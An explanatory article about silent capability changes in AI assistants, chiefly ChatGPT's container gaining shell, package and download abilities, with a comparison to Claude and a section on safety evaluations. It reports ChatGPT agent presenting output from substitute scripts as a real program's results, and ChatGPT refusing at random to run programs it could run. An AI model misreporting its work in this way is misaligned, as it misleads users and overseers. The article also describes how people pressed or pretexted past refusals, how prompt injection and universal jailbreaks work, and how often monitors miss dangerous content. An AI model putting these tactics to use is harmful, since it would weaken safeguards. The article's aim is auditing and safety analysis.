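# Undisclosed capability changes in deployed AI assistants, and how users and auditors detect them

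## What counts as an undisclosed capability change?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on its provider's servers, so the provider can change it at any time, and users see only its output. Many changes affect how well the assistant answers or how it sounds. Others give it a new ability, such as running programs, installing software, downloading files or paying for things. A capability change of this kind is undisclosed if the provider publishes nothing from which a user or an outside auditor could learn of it.

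Such changes are easy to make because the parts of an assistant that let it act are mostly ordinary software and settings around the trained network.

### The parts of an assistant

The *model* is the trained network. It consists of weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer sets by training, and an architecture, which specifies how a computer combines those numbers with an input. A language model takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The *assistant* is the product a person uses, which includes the model and everything around it.

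People often confuse AI models with AI systems, even in official documents. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found the boundary ambiguous in much of this literature. They propose defining a model as only the trained parameters and architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface for input and output. The provider's instructions to the model are then part of the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications.

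Around the model, a typical assistant has the following parts:

- The *system prompt* is the provider's standing instructions, which the model reads before the user's message.
- *Tools* are functions that the model can ask the provider's software to carry out, such as a web search.
- The *container* is an isolated, temporary computing environment in which the assistant runs code and keeps its working files.
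- *Filters* check what goes into the model and what comes out, and block harmful content.
- *Routing* settles which of several models handles a request.
- The *interface* is the web page or app in which the conversation appears.

Engineers call the software that supplies the instructions, runs the tools and sets how long the model reasons the *harness*.

Users are least likely to notice routing. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), GPT-5.3 Instant Mini, a smaller model introduced in April 2026, takes over when a user reaches the usage limit for GPT-5.3 Instant, and it does not appear in the model menu. Since October 2026, the same chat tab has run on GPT-6 Sol for most paying subscribers and on GPT-6 Luna for people on the free and cheap Go plans.

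### How a tool call works

A model produces text and can do nothing else. To let it act, providers use a loop in which the model writes a request and other software fulfils it. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, illustrates the loop with a question about the weather in Paris:

1. The software around the model places a description of the tool in the model's context, the text that the model reads before it answers. Here the description gives a name, get_weather, and one input, a location.
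2. The user asks about the weather in Paris. Instead of an answer, the model writes a structured request that contains the tool's name and the location "Paris".
3. Software outside the model reads the request, runs the weather function and obtains a result, say 25 degrees Celsius.
4. That software sends the result back to the model along with the tool description, the original question and the model's own request. The model then writes its answer, or another tool call if it needs one.

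Tools are presented to the model as text. OpenAI inserts tool descriptions into the system message, in a syntax the model learned in training. These descriptions take up room in the context, and customers pay for them as they do for any other input. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also charges for tool names and descriptions, and it adds a special system prompt whenever a request includes tools.

The third step can happen in different places. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." When a business builds its own product on Claude, the business's software usually executes the call. For some tools, including web search and code execution, Anthropic's servers execute the call and may repeat the loop several times before any reply reaches the customer. In a consumer assistant, the provider normally controls the whole loop, from the tool's description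 to the server that executes the call.

The same loop can let a model use a computer. A *shell* is a program, such as Bash, that takes typed commands and has the operating system carry them out. A *package manager*, such as pip for Python or npm for JavaScript, fetches ready-made software from a collection and installs it. A *sandbox* is a closed-off area where a program can run without reaching the rest of the machine, and usually without free access to the internet. An assistant's container serves as its sandbox.

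Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam (2026), in *From model to agent*, describe how OpenAI connected these pieces for developers. The company's software sends the model the user's prompt, the earlier conversation and the tool instructions. The model writes one or more shell commands, which the software forwards to a container. The software returns the output while the commands are still running, so the model can wait, try something else or answer. The loop ends when the model's reply contains no commands. All network traffic out of the container passes through a proxy, a relay that allows only listed destinations.

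### Why a new ability needs no new model

A provider can add a tool without changing the model. In OpenAI's interface for developers, shell access is one entry in a request's list of tools. Network access is a separate setting, off by default, and a customer who wants it names the domains that the container may reach. OpenAI's example permits GitHub and two sites that distribute Python packages, then has the model install two packages. An assistant can therefore gain an ability when someone adds a permitted site, even if its list of tools stays the same. The software inside the container can also change. OpenAI lists Python, Node.js, Java, PHP, Ruby and Go among the languages installed there, and warns that the underlying operating system "may change over time".

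The provider of a consumer assistant makes these choices. To add a tool, its engineers write a description, connect a function on their servers and switch it on. The model's weights don't change, so its version name can stay the same. The user's app sends messages and displays replies but doesn't run the tool, so it needs no update unless the tool needs a new button. The practice extends beyond the big laboratories. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn*, a 2026 paper on LinkedIn's support assistant, describes a design in which configuration determines tool use, and changes to prompts and workflows don't require redeploying the program that runs the assistant.

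Settings alone will not make an old model good at programming, because a tool is of little use to a model that has not learned to call it. Xu and colleagues note that OpenAI trained GPT-5.2 and later models to propose shell commands, and that the shell tool depends on this training. Anthropic trained Claude on thousands of successful examples that use the exact format of its standard tools, and reports that Claude calls those tools more reliably than custom ones that do the same job. Once a model has been trained, though, the provider can connect the tool months later, or only for some customers.

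Whether a new tool changes an assistant's capabilities when the network stays the same depends on the definition of "capability", and writers on AI risk use the word in different ways. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a 2025 paper on AI systems that escape human control, separates a system's capabilities from its affordances, meaning the resources and opportunities for action that its surroundings offer. For example, an AI system without email access cannot exercise its capability to communicate by email. By this definition, a new tool is a new affordance. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, applies "affordance" to a system's components and design, and counts executing code as a capability of the whole system. The second usage fits this subject better because users deal with the whole assistant and care whether it can now run code,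 but the first explains why testing the model alone can miss the change.

### Silent updates

The nearest established term is *silent update*. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines it as any change that "materially affects" how a deployed system behaves towards its users and that the provider has not made public. Abraham and Bucknall developed the definition for a scorecard of how providers document changes, and they limit it to hosted services. A developer cannot remotely alter a model that someone has downloaded and runs on their own computer.

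The paper also contains two other wordings, which differ slightly from the first. The abstract defines a silent update as one made without public disclosure, a new version number or a fresh evaluation. Taken literally, this would exclude a change if the provider re-tested the system and told nobody. The wording used for scoring is stricter and treats a change as silent unless a disclosure links it to a specific named version and an effective date. That requirement is sensible for changes to a model but works poorly for tools. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT subscribers could upload audio files and have them transcribed. The entry is dated and describes the ability clearly but names no model version, so this is a silent update under the strict wording even though it plainly isn't one under the broader wording. The broader wording is more useful here, although it doesn't specify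 how large an effect must be to count as "material".

Abraham and Bucknall sort changes after release into three layers:

| Layer | What can change there |
|---|---|
| Model | The weights, through further training, distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) or quantization (storing the weights at lower numerical precision) |
| System | System prompts, filters, retrieval of documents, tool access, routing, the computing budget for each answer, and the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens |
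| Surface | Differences between the chatbot and the service for developers, and the replacement of one model by another in the middle of a session |

Tool access belongs to the system layer, and most undisclosed gains in ability probably arise there. Other layers can also contribute. Further training may teach a model to use a tool it previously handled badly, and a new routing rule may send a request to a model that can write shell commands instead of one that cannot. These changes look much alike from outside because in each case the assistant carries out a task it used to decline.

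An undisclosed capability change is a silent update that gives the assistant a new ability. A change of tone does not count. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI adjusted GPT-5.3 Instant to use fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" and recorded the change in its release notes, but the change did not let users do anything new with ChatGPT. Changes in quality and tone are still indirectly relevant, because researchers have studied them for longer and some of the methods that detect them also detect changes to the system around a model.

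### Four grades of disclosure

Disclosure is a matter of degree, and it helps to separate four grades.

A change is **announced** when the provider states what the assistant can now do, at about the time it becomes able to do it. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI introduced "dots", agents inside ChatGPT that continue to work between conversations, and stated that each has its own cloud computer. Six weeks later it added a payment feature. According to *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of OpenAI's release notes, a dot can make purchases, and the user approves the merchant, the items and the total before it pays. An announcement may still reach only part of the public. OpenAI told developers about a hosted container in which an agent can install software and run scripts, but a ChatGPT subscriber would not look on a developers' page, and that page concerns a different product.

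**A capability can be announced under a name that hides what it does.** In September 2025 Anthropic announced that Claude could create and edit files. When the programmer and blogger Simon Willison switched the feature on, he found a container in which Claude could run shell commands, execute Python and Node.js code, and install packages with pip (*My review of Claude's new Code Interpreter*, 2025). Anthropic called the feature "Upgraded file creation and analysis", and Willison complained that the launch announcement avoided mentioning code execution. But Anthropic had not concealed the facts. The announcement ended with a warning about internet access, and a help article mentioned Python scripts and listed the sites the container could reach. A careful auditor would have found these details, but a user who read only the headline would have expected help with spreadsheets.

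A capability change is **documented late** when the ability works for some time before the provider describes it. Clear examples are hard to establish because one needs to know both when the ability began working and when the provider documented it. A possible case appears in *New Hosted Shell Tool in responses API*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. Developers had found a hosted shell in the playground, the company's page for trying out its models, but could not find it in the documentation. The evidence is thin. The playground returned an error when one of them tried the shell, so it may not yet have worked. Another participant suspected that a machine had written the reply confirming that the tool was undocumented. OpenAI's documentation now covers the setting they had noticed, and the delay may have been short.

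**Never documented.** The ability works, but no description of it appears anywhere. In January 2026, Willison (2026) reported new abilities in ChatGPT for which he could find no documentation, in *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*. To show that an ability was never documented, someone has to search the release notes, help pages, developer documentation and system cards (the documents in which developers report their safety tests), and even a thorough search covers only what was published by that day. If the provider publishes a description later, the case becomes one of late documentation, though people will have used the assistant in the meantime without being told what it could do.

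## What did ChatGPT gain without an announcement, and how was it found?

In January 2026, Willison reported an upgrade to a ChatGPT feature that OpenAI had launched in 2023 as Code Interpreter and later called Advanced Data Analysis. At first it let the model run Python programs in a container, on files the user had uploaded. By the time of the report, the model could also run shell commands there, write programs in about ten more languages, install packages and fetch files from the web. Users worked this out from log entries, small experiments and the contents of the container.

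### The code interpreter from 2023 to 2025

A few users had early access to Code Interpreter in the spring of 2023, and OpenAI opened it to ChatGPT Plus subscribers that July. As a precaution, the container had no internet connection. According to Datanami's *OpenAI Releases ChatGPT Code Interpreter, ‘Your Personal Data Analyst’* (2023), OpenAI promised "strict network controls to prevent external internet access from executed code". A Python program in the container could not open a web page, call another company's service or download a package, so users had only the packages OpenAI had installed in advance.

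They soon found ways around this. Willison's *Expanding ChatGPT Code Interpreter with Python packages, Deno and Lua* describes a method he discovered in April 2023. Python packages often come as "wheels", which are single, ready-to-install files. He downloaded wheels from PyPI, the public collection of Python packages, uploaded them to the chat and had ChatGPT install them. The installed packages lasted only for that chat session, and he also had to upload any other packages they needed.

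The same trick worked for whole programming languages. Deno, a program that runs JavaScript, comes as a single file. Willison uploaded it, and ChatGPT wrote Python code that unpacked it, made it executable and started it. Lua took more work because he had to find out which version of Linux the container used, then obtain a copy of Lua built for it. He compiled PHP in much the same way.

ChatGPT often told Willison that it could not run uploaded programs, but it ran them when he persisted. For PHP, he suggested telling ChatGPT that he was writing an article about errors and needed to see the error message. A year later, the blog post *Secrets of the ChatGPT Linux system* (2024) reported similar refusals. It explains how to have ChatGPT run *whoami*, a shell command that prints the current user's name, from inside a Python program. ChatGPT sometimes replied that the environment did not allow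 system commands. These refusals seemed random, and the post advises opening a new chat and trying again. Shell commands therefore already worked in 2024 when run through Python, and a denial from ChatGPT was poor evidence that it lacked an ability.

In July 2024, Willison described in *pip install GPT* a more elaborate workaround by Nico Ritschel, who had built a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a user configures. Custom GPTs could call outside web services, and a service could return up to ten files, which ChatGPT saved where Code Interpreter could read them. Ritschel's service fetched a wheel from PyPI and, if it was too large to return whole, split it into 9.5-megabyte pieces. He configured the custom GPT to join the pieces and install the result. The code in the container never contacted the internet, so the network block stayed intact.

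The later upgrade gave most people a new ability. Determined users could already install packages and run other languages through these workarounds, but they had to know the trick and supply the software, or find someone else's custom GPT. After the upgrade, ChatGPT could install a package without being asked while it answered an ordinary question from someone who had never heard of packages.

ChatGPT's old limits still held in September 2025. On 9 September, Willison compared it with a new feature of Claude and wrote that the two key differences were that Claude could install additional Python packages and that it came with Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. He also wrote that ChatGPT's code interpreter had no internet access.

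### The skills folder, December 2025

Elias Judin, a ChatGPT user, found the first sign of change, a new folder called "skills" in the container. Willison (2025) reported the discovery on 12 December 2025 in *OpenAI are quietly adopting skills, now available in ChatGPT and Codex CLI*. A *skill* here is a set of written instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with scripts and other files, in a format Anthropic had introduced for Claude that October. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly adopts Anthropic’s modular skills framework to boost agent capabilities*, Judin found the folder while using a model labelled "5.2 pro" and posted copies of the files on GitHub.

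Willison easily checked the discovery by asking ChatGPT for a zip file of the folder. The file he downloaded contained instructions for spreadsheets, Word documents and PDFs. The PDF instructions named a Python library for producing the file and told the model to turn the pages into images after each meaningful change and inspect every image before continuing.

The files in the folder might have been leftovers that the model never read, so Willison also gave ChatGPT a task they applied to. He asked for a PDF on the fruiting of New Zealand's rimu trees and what it meant for the breeding season of the kākāpō, a flightless parrot. ChatGPT displayed the message "Reading skill.md for PDF creation guidelines" and worked for just over eleven minutes. It made images of its pages, found black squares where the font lacked the letters "ā" and "ō", and switched to another font. The instructions prescribe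 this procedure, so ChatGPT was clearly using the files.

The folder contained guidance and a few scripts, and it probably improved documents that ChatGPT could already attempt. It is a borderline case under the definition used here, closer to a change in quality than to a new ability. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 one day before Judin's discovery. In the release notes, it credited the new model with more polished spreadsheets and better slideshows but did not mention instruction files. Someone who compared ChatGPT's documents before and after that week could not have separated the effect of the model from that of the folder.

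About two weeks earlier, OpenAI had openly added experimental support for the skills format to Codex CLI, its command-line programming tool, whose source code is public. It announced skills to ChatGPT customers on 6 March 2026, twelve weeks after Willison's post, in its *ChatGPT Enterprise Edu release notes*. That entry covers skills that a customer's own staff write and share. A later help article, *Skills in ChatGPT*, names only one skill that accounts include by default, a helper for writing other skills. Neither text describes the built-in instructions for PDFs and spreadsheets that Judin had found.

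### What Willison found in January 2026

On 26 January 2026, six weeks after the skills folder, Willison described a much larger change. The table lists the new abilities alongside the workarounds they replaced.

| Task | Before the upgrade | In January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Run a shell command | Indirectly, from a Python program | Directly |
| Run a program in another language | The user uploads the software for that language | JavaScript, Ruby, Perl, PHP, Go, Java, Swift, Kotlin, C and C++ work without an upload |
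| Install a package | The user uploads the package files, or a custom GPT fetches them | The usual pip and npm commands work |
| Bring a file from the web into the container | The user downloads it and uploads it again | ChatGPT downloads it |

#### File downloads

Willison noticed the download tool by accident when he asked GPT-5.2 Thinking to show Los Angeles's air quality over the last 20 years. While the model worked, ChatGPT displayed a summary of its reasoning. One line mentioned a plan to fetch an Excel file with "the container.download tool", which Willison had never heard of. ChatGPT's shared transcripts leave this summary out, so he had to publish a screenshot.

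Willison then asked ChatGPT to describe the tool without searching the web. It replied that the tool takes a web address and a location in the container, and saves the file there. Models can invent plausible descriptions of tools, so Willison tested this one by having ChatGPT download a file from a server whose logs he could read. The log showed a request labelled "ChatGPT-User" from a Microsoft data centre in Iowa.

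The log is the best evidence in his account because a machine outside OpenAI's control produced it. It proves that something acting for ChatGPT fetched the file, but not whether the request came from the container or from a separate service that passed the file along. A separate service is more likely, since the container's own web requests fail.

The tool does not accept every address. When Willison asked ChatGPT to make up an address with extra text at the end and download from it, the attempt failed with an error stating that the address had not been "viewed in conversation before" and that ChatGPT must first open it with its web tool. This kind of rule makes it harder for an attacker to smuggle private data out of a conversation inside a web address. Willison compared it to a rule in Claude's web-fetching tool, which accepts addresses that the user typed or that came from trustworthy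 search results. That comparison is his interpretation, since the error message shows only that the web tool must have opened the address earlier in the conversation.

He also tried to get around the rule through the web tool. A short made-up address went through, but a filter stopped a longer one that contained the earlier part of the conversation. He concluded that the design was probably safe, but said he would like an experienced security researcher to attack it harder.

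#### Shell commands and other languages

Willison tested the shell with a single request, "npm install a fun package and demonstrate using it". ChatGPT chose cowsay, which draws a cow with a speech bubble in text characters. Clicking the words "Thought for 32s" above the answer opened a panel called Activity, which listed the shell commands and their raw output. The panel showed that the first installation attempt left no packages installed and that the second ended with "added 41 packages in 2s".

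Willison relied on this panel because a model can write in its answer that it ran a command when it did not. The panel shows the command logs, which he considered impossible for the model to fake. These logs are weaker evidence than an outside server's log because OpenAI runs the machines and displays the logs, but they are good enough to establish whether ChatGPT can run a shell command.

Later in the same session he had ChatGPT write and run a program that prints "Hello, world" in one language after another. Ten additional languages worked, but Rust did not because the container lacked it. The count of ten may be slightly too high, since Perl, for example, comes with most Linux systems, and a Python program could perhaps have started it before the upgrade.

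In March 2026, another user listed the software in ChatGPT's container in *Preinstalled languages and toolchains in "ChatGPT sandbox VM"* (hyle, 2026). The list includes all ten languages but not Rust, as in Willison's tests, and has the same versions of Node.js and npm that appeared in his Activity panel. This match makes it unlikely that Willison had seen a temporary experiment on his account. Some of the listed Python packages have version numbers from February 2026, so OpenAI had updated the container since his tests.

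#### Package installation

The successful installation was puzzling because OpenAI still blocked network requests from the container, and npm normally has to fetch packages from a public website. In another session, Willison told ChatGPT to explore its own environment and work out how the installation had succeeded.

ChatGPT found the explanation in the container's environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they start. These settings sent pip, npm and a second Python installer, uv, to a server on OpenAI's internal network instead of to the public package collections. The server acted as a proxy, supplying a copy of each package, so the container didn't need to reach any other server. One setting listed the network mode as packages only.

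This is why pip and npm can fetch packages even though the container blocks all ordinary web requests from Python and other code. Willison (2026) reported both results in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment*, a summary of the tests. A program that tries to read a news site will fail, but ChatGPT can install a package that a stranger published. The summary calls the internal collections "curated", but the tests did not establish whether OpenAI screens packages for malicious code or copies whatever the public collections hold.

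The container also had settings for the package collections of Go, Java and Rust, and for Docker, a system for packaging whole applications, though it contained neither Rust nor Docker. Willison thought the settings might point to future features. They could also come from a template OpenAI uses for several kinds of container, so they are weak evidence of any plan.

#### Who had the new abilities

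Companies often try out features on a small share of accounts, and Willison first suspected he had stumbled into such a preview. He repeated some of his experiments with a free account and found the new features there too, so they were not reserved for paying subscribers. This test can't show that every account in every country had them, and he did not specify which experiments he repeated.

Finally, Willison asked ChatGPT to list all its tools, with their exact names and descriptions. It listed 19 groups, including web search, image generation, memory and read-only access to Gmail. The "container" group had four functions: run a command, send input to a running program, display an image, and download a file. A list written by a model may contain errors, but he had already confirmed the command and download functions by other means. He reported no test of the input function, which, if it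 works as described, also lets ChatGPT operate programs that stop to ask the user questions.

The descriptions of the two Python tools in the same list still stated that internet access was off. This was accurate for Python code, but anyone who read only those two entries would have got the wrong idea of what the assistant as a whole could do.

### Did OpenAI ever document the upgrade?

Willison had looked for documentation and found none. OpenAI's ChatGPT release notes from October 2025 to May 2026 have no entry on shell commands, additional languages, package installation or the download tool. The entry for 26 January 2026, the day of his post, is about search results in voice conversations.

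OpenAI did record much smaller changes in the same months. On 13 February it noted that the "Select All" shortcut now left out the buttons and menus around a conversation, and on 27 February that it had fixed a flickering button. The entry closest to the upgrade, from 19 February, announces interactive code blocks, which let users write, edit and preview code inside the chat. It does not mention the container or any of the abilities Willison found.

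The upgrade is also missing from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business release notes* for September 2025 to March 2026 and from its Enterprise and Edu notes for November 2025 to May 2026. Administrators use these pages to decide which features their staff may have. The pages covered new permissions for calendars and shared mailboxes, but not ChatGPT's new ability to install third-party software in its container.

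The most natural place for a description is OpenAI's help article on the feature, *Data analysis with ChatGPT*, but its 2026 version covers only Python, which ChatGPT runs in a notebook that keeps its data between steps. The article doesn't mention the shell, package installation or the download tool. Under "Constraints", OpenAI writes that the Python environment "cannot make external web requests or API calls" and advises users to upload any outside data or connect a source. The statement about Python is literally consistent with Willison's tests, but the advice doesn't fit, because ChatGPT had found and downloaded an air-quality spreadsheet without help. A careful reader of the article would wrongly conclude that ChatGPT can't bring outside files into the container.

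OpenAI evidently did not treat the technology as confidential. Its developer guides cover the hosted shell, and OpenAI's *Skills* explains how to load skills into it. But users cannot learn from these guides which tools OpenAI has turned on in ChatGPT.

On this evidence, OpenAI did not document the upgrade in the release notes or the help article, the two places where a user would look first.

### What is still unknown

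The upgrade became available between 9 September 2025, when ChatGPT still lacked package installation and Node.js, and 26 January 2026. Two clues suggest December. First, in the PDF instructions that Willison downloaded on 12 December, OpenAI warned the model that it might need to install some packages with pip. That advice would be useless in a container where pip always fails, but OpenAI could have written it for another product or ahead of the launch, and Willison did not report testing pip that day. Second, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had trained to propose shell commands, reached ChatGPT on 11 December. A saved conversation from the autumn showing whether pip worked would narrow the range.

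It is also unclear whether OpenAI added the abilities, such as the shell and the download tool, at the same time. Willison wrote only that the upgrade seemed to have happened "at some point in the past few months".

Neither the release notes nor the help article mentions a safety test of the container with its new tools, though OpenAI may have run one. The restriction to packages and the rule on web addresses show that its engineers had thought about data leaving the container. But outsiders can't tell from them whether anyone tested how the model behaves with a shell and outside software, or whether they did so before free users got access.

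Nothing in the record suggests that OpenAI wanted to hide the upgrade. ChatGPT described the download tool when asked, and the Activity panel showed the shell commands to anyone who opened it. Willison blamed the lack of an announcement on poor habits in keeping the release notes up to date. Alternatively, OpenAI may have seen the upgrade as an internal improvement to an existing feature that didn't call for an announcement. Both explanations fit the facts equally well.

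### Claude's file creation feature

Claude had gained very similar abilities four months earlier, with the file creation feature that Anthropic announced in September 2025. Willison investigated that feature in much the same way, and comparing the two cases shows how much even a poorly named announcement helps.

He first asked Claude to tell him everything it could about its shell and Python environments. Claude ran commands to find out, and he checked its summary against the displayed output. The container ran Ubuntu Linux with 9 gigabytes of memory and about 5 gigabytes of disk space.

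Next Willison tested the network. Claude tried to fetch data from two websites and got a "forbidden" error both times. On a hunch, he told it to install a Python package with pip, and that worked. The container's settings pointed to a proxy, and he inferred that the proxy allowed only a fixed list of sites. His later investigation of ChatGPT went the same way up to this point, but with Claude he then found the list in Anthropic's help article. It consisted of Anthropic's own services, GitHub, and the sites that distribute Python and JavaScript packages.

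With that list, Willison could compare his inference with the provider's statement. An auditor could also return months later and test whether the container reaches a site that is not on the list. ChatGPT's users had no such list, so they could only record what worked on a given day.

Claude's users could also turn the feature on or off with its own switch in the settings, next to a warning that network access carried security risks. In the help article, Anthropic explained how an attacker might trick Claude into running untrusted code or sending private data to a third party, and said it had tested the feature's security, including with simulated attacks. It advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it did anything unexpected. Willison thought this unfairly shifted the problem onto users, though he wasn't sure what more Anthropic could do.

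The name also made the feature easy to confuse with an older one, "Analysis tool", which ran JavaScript in the user's browser. "Upgraded file creation and analysis" sounds like a better version of that tool, but the new feature ran code on Anthropic's servers. Turning on either feature turned off the other.

Access also did not follow the announcement exactly. Anthropic offered the preview to subscribers on its Max, Team and Enterprise plans and said Pro subscribers would get it in the coming weeks. But Willison, who had a Pro plan, found the switch in his settings on the day of the announcement. He guessed that Anthropic had given his account early access without his realising it.

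## Why does a new tool matter to a safety assessment?

Before a release, developers test a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computers. The results describe one version of the model, with certain tools and with certain safeguards on or off. If the provider later connects a shell, the earlier conclusions may no longer hold, even though the model is the same. The upgrade to ChatGPT's container raises this concern because it gave an assistant already in wide use new ways to act.

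### From the tested system to the deployed one

A developer that concludes its assistant would give a novice little help with a biological weapon usually relies on two findings: the model failed at some of the necessary tasks, and the safeguards blocked its help with the others. A new tool can undermine both. A model that failed a task because it could not run a specialised program may succeed once it can install that program. A filter that checks only the assistant's replies will miss work that the model does inside a container and never displays. Tools also bring in outside material, such as web pages and software packages, where an attacker can plant instructions or malicious code.

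Before applying an old test result to an assistant with a new tool, the developer needs a reason to think that the tool doesn't affect the risk, or that the original testers gave the model something at least as powerful. Either may well be true, but somebody has to check. A new tool doesn't necessarily make an assistant dangerous. A calendar tool, for instance, adds nothing to a model's knowledge of viruses.

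OpenAI accepts part of this argument. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) calls the company's test results a "lower bound" on what the model can do, and adds that longer runs, further training or different software around the model could bring out more.

### How much tools add

In 2023 Tom Davidson and co-authors surveyed tools, better prompts and other ways to improve a model without expensive retraining. They estimated that most of these raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Their estimates are for models that are now obsolete.

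More recent figures come from tests that developers ran with and without tools. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, contains several of these comparisons. R&D World (2026) collected others from the launch documents of slightly older models.

| Test | Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chartography | Fable 5.1 | 42.6% | 86.2% |
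| Chartography | Opus 5 | 29.6% | 83.0% |
| BenchCAD | Fable 5.1 | 0.437 | 0.843 |
| BenchCAD | Opus 5 | 0.366 | 0.821 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% |
| ArXivMath | Mythos 5.1 | 91.33% | 93.88% |
| GDP.pdf | Fable 5.1 | 85.4% | 85.1% |

Chartography has 100 tasks that involve reading specialised charts, such as contour maps and the survival curves in medical papers. In BenchCAD, the model sees pictures of a machine part and writes code that reproduces it. The score measures how much the two shapes overlap, and 1 is a perfect match. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions that are hard even for specialists, and ArXivMath has 49 problems from recent mathematical research. GDP.pdf tests work with long professional documents.

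The tools in the chart, machine-part and document tests were a container with the files and standard software libraries, and a function for cropping images. These tools are ordinary, and ChatGPT has had a similar container since 2023, but they doubled Fable 5.1's score on charts and nearly doubled it on machine parts.

On the chart test, the tools also made far more difference than a new model did. Fable 5, the previous version, scored 36.6% without tools, so the move to Fable 5.1 added six points. Giving Fable 5 the container and the cropping function added almost 48 points. Anthropic published a system card of more than 200 pages for the new model, but a provider can connect a container to an existing model without publishing anything.

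But tools help unusually much with charts, because a short program can measure an exact value in an image better than a model that only looks at it. On GDP.pdf, the same tools made almost no difference to Fable 5.1's score, although they raised Fable 5's from 82.7% to 87.1%. The gain on ArXivMath was five more correct answers in 196 attempts. Scores on knowledge tests such as Humanity's Last Exam need extra care because a model that can search the web may find the published answer. Anthropic blocks websites known to discuss that exam and has another model check the transcripts for copied answers.

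Depending on the task and the model, a tool can therefore leave the score unchanged or almost triple it, as it did for Opus 5 on charts. The effect is hard to guess in advance, which is a reason to measure it. But none of these tests involves weapons or hacking, and a large gain in reading charts is not evidence of a large gain in anything dangerous. The best evidence on dangerous tasks comes from an earlier product.

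### ChatGPT agent, a tool addition assessed as a release

In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which could operate a web browser on a remote computer, run code in a terminal with limited network access, research a question across many websites and read from connected accounts such as Google Drive. OpenAI had offered some of these abilities in separate products, but it treated the combination as a major release and published a full system card. The agent also ran on a new model from the same family as OpenAI's o3, so comparisons with o3 reflect both the tools and further training.

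#### The biological risk rating

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for tracking risks of severe harm, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this but treated it as High as a precaution. Its earlier models had come close to the threshold, and it reasoned that several small gains could together bring a model to that level. The same reasoning applies to a series of small tool additions, none of which seems to need a new assessment.

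Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT agent was the first product OpenAI gave this rating. The article interpreted the rating to mean that the model can give novices such help, which is a stronger claim than OpenAI made.

SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological threats, ran some of the most informative tests. Eight of its staff used the agent through ChatGPT, with a "helpful-only" version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests. They found it better than o3 at tasks that depend on searching and comparing sources, and about as good at tasks that gain little from this. It correctly answered four of ten questions that called for a thorough search of the scientific literature, while o3 averaged 1.5. It failed on 15 hard virology questions, as o3 had.

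One would expect this pattern if the tools were responsible for much of the improvement, but the evidence is limited. SecureBio used only ten questions and chose ones that o3 usually got wrong, which biases the comparison against o3. In OpenAI's own tests, web browsing helped somewhat with questions about practical laboratory knowledge, but the agent with browsing did no better than earlier models on 350 virology troubleshooting questions.

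The product seemed to change during SecureBio's work. The agent had been carrying out long series of searches, reasoning and code, but then it began to answer after a single step of about 15 seconds. It scored lower than o3 on two of SecureBio's tests, and anyone who relied on those scores alone would have underrated the system. OpenAI reports the episode in the card but does not explain what changed.

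In another test, SecureBio asked the agent to generate protein sequences with a specialised design program. The agent could not install or run the program. It wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's real results. Six months later, ordinary ChatGPT could install software packages. It might still have failed to run this program, which may need hardware or files that the container lacks, and ChatGPT agent was a different product with a different model. But the container's limits may have caused the agent's failure, and if so, OpenAI could fix the problem without training a new model.

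Seven outside experts also tried the agent for three to five hours each. They rated it highly on knowledge questions and lower on tasks that required it to act. OpenAI suggests that incomplete responses and technical glitches may explain the difference. Engineers routinely fix these problems, so a poor score caused by such faults may soon be out of date.

#### The safeguards

The High rating required OpenAI to add safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for such misuse and set up two automated monitors for all of the agent's traffic, including user messages, calls to external tools and final answers. A fast classifier picks out material related to biology, and a reasoning model then assesses whether that material is too dangerous to show. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier missed 4% of biology-related material. On a deliberately difficult set of examples,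 the reasoning model missed about 16% of the dangerous material. OpenAI also bans users who seek help with biological weapons.

OpenAI then had others attack these defences. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found seven universal attacks that could each defeat the safeguards across many different requests. OpenAI patched all seven. It also ran a trial in which people without a biology background answered questions about producing two biological agents. They scored 50.5% on the first and 36.9% on the second with ChatGPT agent, compared with 44.7% and 37.8% with search engines but no AI model. OpenAI designed the trial to detect only large effects, so a moderate benefit from ChatGPT agent remains possible.

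A second set of safeguards addressed *prompt injection*, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file for the assistant to follow. The company warned that such attacks could do more damage than in earlier products because the agent had more tools at once. OpenAI restricted the terminal's network access to downloading images and certain datasets, and turned off ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. The agent asks for confirmation before a purchase, and it pauses if the user looks away while it is working in an email or bank account.

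These limits mattered because training alone gave only partial protection. In the visual browser, the model ignored 95% of irrelevant instructions planted on web pages, but it resisted only 67% of attacks that required it to fetch sensitive data and send it elsewhere. Operator, the earlier browsing product, resisted 75% of such attacks when it ran on o3. OpenAI tested the model without the other defences, so the complete product was presumably safer.

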